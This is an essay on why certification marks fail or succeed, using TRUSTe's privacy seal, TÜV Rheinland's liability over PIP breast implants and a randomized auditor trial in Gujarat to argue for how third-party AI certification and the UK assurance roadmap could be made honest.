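Under American trademark law, the owner of a certification mark may not sell the goods it certifies, must control how others use the mark, and may not turn away a product that meets its standards. An owner who breaks these rules can lose the registration. So when experienced testers think something is wrong with a model, the owner can act on their judgement only if its written standards allow for that.

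### The TRUSTe privacy seal

The American company TRUSTe sold seals to websites that met its privacy requirements. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked the seal holders against data from SiteAdvisor, whose software automatically visited websites, entered a new email address in each sign-up form, counted the junk mail that followed, and scanned downloads for spyware. The study covered about half a million popular sites.

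| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the rival BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with the seal still did worse when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

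A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

The table shows 0.17 per cent on the left and 0.38 per cent on the right, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, meaning that the sites with the most to hide had the most to gain from a seal and could easily get one. TRUSTe charged holders up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on their self-assessments. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The membership also seems to have become less trustworthy over time. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 holders from January 1998 untrustworthy, but by January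 2006 there were 1,554 holders, of which it rated 3.4 per cent untrustworthy.

BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and got better results, but with only 287 sites, results that good would occur by chance about one time in fourteen. Its checks were slow, few sites applied, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants. A strict certifier can lose the market to a lenient one if buyers can't tell their seals apart.

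In its reply, TRUSTe (2006) argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also said that one of the worst sites Edelman named had never held a seal and was on the public member list by mistake.

The reply has some merit. TRUSTe said its seal showed that a site followed its own privacy policy. If that policy allowed the site to pass on email addresses, the site could cause its users to get large amounts of junk mail and still comply. The narrow claim may have been true of many sites that failed SiteAdvisor's tests. But users seem to have taken the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and a seal that showed only compliance with a policy few people read would have been worth much less to the sites that bought it.

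In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the annual checks it had promised for every mark holder. TRUSTe said the missed checks were less than 10 per cent of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. It settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check.

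The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved after a public consultation, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or who takes part in it. It also bars TRUSTe from giving clients inaccurate wording to use. An AI certifier that supplies a badge and a suggested sentence for the sales page should hold itself to the same rule.

### What the courts required of TÜV Rheinland

TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, the French firm that filled breast implants with unapproved silicone. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV's auditors visited the factory eight times, announced every visit, and never inspected the business records or had the implants examined. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports TÜV's defence that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process and never to check the implants themselves.

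The courts took years to settle whether that was enough. A French commercial court held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German woman's claim. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* emphasises the court's finding that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's records. But the court also held that once there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps needed to find out.

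France's highest civil court followed the same reasoning in 2018 and overturned the ruling that had favoured TÜV (Jones Day, *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, 2019). In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV liable. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges said TÜV should have noticed that the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier did not match the number of implants it made. They ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case that covered more than 13,000 women.

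*Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that France's highest court accepted in 2024 that a certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections, including unannounced ones, that could have exposed a defect. As TÜV points out, the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud, but a certifier can be deceived and also be careless.

For the triage company, the equivalent of the gel invoices might be a server log showing five releases in a year when the company submitted only four versions for testing. An auditor who has seen that log can't honestly keep relying on the release committee's minutes alone. EU medical device law now also requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers like this one without notice at least once every five years.

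### Changing who pays the auditor

TRUSTe and TÜV Rheinland both charged the companies they certified. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when that changes. The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The researchers studied 473 of these factories and left about half in the usual system.

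For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Separate teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories.

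Auditing firms that worked with factories in both groups reported more honestly under the new rules. The usual system had therefore given ordinary auditors a reason to lie, so replacing a few dishonest ones would not have fixed the problem.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The factories also had a regulator to fear, while a company that buys a voluntary mark does not. Pollution readings are also easy to check, because a second team can measure the same chimney again. A laboratory could do something similar with the triage model by running the same version on fresh X-rays, but two honest laboratories might disagree about a chat assistant.

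### Making it easier to refuse

Random assignment could work for AI wherever the law requires an outside assessment. Developers would pay into a pool, and a public authority would choose a certification body at random from those competent to assess that kind of product. A voluntary scheme could copy the rechecks, but it can't easily copy random assignment, because a developer that dislikes its assigned certifier can buy a different mark.

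Suppose a certification body approves 50 products a year, including 10 that should have failed. If its accreditation body picks 10 of the 50 at random and sends them to another laboratory, the sample has a more than 90% chance of including at least one that should have failed. A certification body that knows this has a good reason to refuse such products.

Merrill's laboratory was protected differently, because the fire insurers that backed it lost money when a bad product burned down a building. Insurers that cover AI systems would have a similar reason to want accurate tests if they pay for the testing.

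Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, and these bodies may not compete with one another, so a certifier can't easily threaten to take its business elsewhere. But approving a certifier doesn't replace rechecking its work. TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated notified body throughout the PIP affair.

A public register would help hospitals. ISO/IEC 17065 lets a scheme keep its full list private, as long as the certification body confirms on request whether a certificate is valid. For AI, each entry should give the certificate's full scope, the method of assessment and the expiry date, and stay visible after the certificate ends. The Brooklyn buyer in 1922 could expose a false claim because UL kept a list. Somebody also has to check the register, as TRUSTe's mistaken entry shows.

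Figures on refusals are informative but easy to misread. A buyer can learn little from TRUSTe's 12 per cent, because a strict certifier may refuse few applicants if the weak ones stay away or fix their products first. A certification body should also publish how many products failed their first assessment and why, how many certificates it later suspended or withdrew, and whether its own staff or an outsider found the fault. If it has withdrawn almost no certificates in ten years, it probably isn't looking very hard for faults.

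EU medical device rules already require notified bodies to enter refused, suspended and withdrawn certificates in a public database, and require manufacturers to disclose an earlier refusal when they apply to a new notified body. The AI Act requires notified bodies to report refusals to the authorities and to one another, which makes it harder for a developer to hide a failure by trying again elsewhere. Buyers who rely on voluntary marks get these protections only if the scheme's owner provides them.

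Liability means a certification body can lose from a wrong approval as well as from an unwelcome refusal. In the Aix case, €3,000 for each of 13,000 women comes to €39 million. By contrast, Edelman noticed that TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates, so TRUSTe stood to lose very little from a wrong approval. A hospital should check for such a clause before giving a mark any weight.

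Heavy liability would also have drawbacks, because certifiers would charge more and claim less. The rule from the PIP cases is a reasonable middle course for AI. Under it, a certifier need not find every fault, but it has to investigate when records, complaints or monitoring data suggest one.

### The British roadmap

The UK has started with the assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that the British AI assurance market had 524 companies and that the quality of their services was unclear. Some assessors held certificates of competence, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

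The department considered certifying individual assessors, certifying processes such as a bias audit, and accrediting assurance firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was not mature enough for the other options. It also warned that certifying a process might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. The plan did not include certifying AI products.

Work on the roadmap has continued, although the government that published it has left office. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the promised consortium began in partnership with BCS, the professional body for IT. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. In September 2026 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement standards body, asked for evidence on which AI testing problems to tackle first. *Have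 your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) notes that buyers need to know how uncertain a test result is and how far it applies in their own setting, which a badge does not show.

Training assessors and improving measurements before awarding product marks makes sense. But the roadmap lists unclear quality, scarce skills, poor access to information and too little innovation as the barriers to a good market, and omits that clients choose and pay their assessors. Gujarat already required audit firms to employ qualified staff, and the firms still reported what their clients wanted. A professional register would help more if assessors could be struck off for signing false reports, because they would then risk their careers by pleasing a client.

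### Evidence that an AI mark is honest

Researchers could repeat the TRUSTe comparison for AI. They would take products that do the same job, some with the mark and some without, and have an independent laboratory measure the property named on the certificate, using data that none of the companies had seen. They should also measure what buyers assume the certificate covers. Marked products could do better on the certified property while buyers still misunderstand what the certificate covers, as may have happened with TRUSTe's seal. UL 3115 and the joint TÜV programme are still too new to have produced enough certificates for this study.

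Researchers could now test whether buyers understand the UL badge by showing it, as it appears on a sales page, to 300 people who buy software for hospitals. They would ask whether the badge means that somebody outside the company ran the model, that the certificate covers the version now on sale, and that the model makes few mistakes. Half of the buyers would also see one plain sentence, such as "Reviewed from documents, version 3.1 only, June 2026". If most people who see the badge alone believe something false, the certification body should license it only with the sentence. If the sentence doesn't help, the badge has to change.

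The certification body could also pay into a fund that lets its accreditation body choose 59 current certificates at random and have another laboratory repeat the assessments. If the repeat assessments confirmed all 59, the formula for clean tests would support the claim that at most 5 per cent of the certificates are unsound. The accreditation body should publish the result even if some fail. The certification body would provide even better evidence by withdrawing a certificate from one of its largest clients over a fault its own staff had found.
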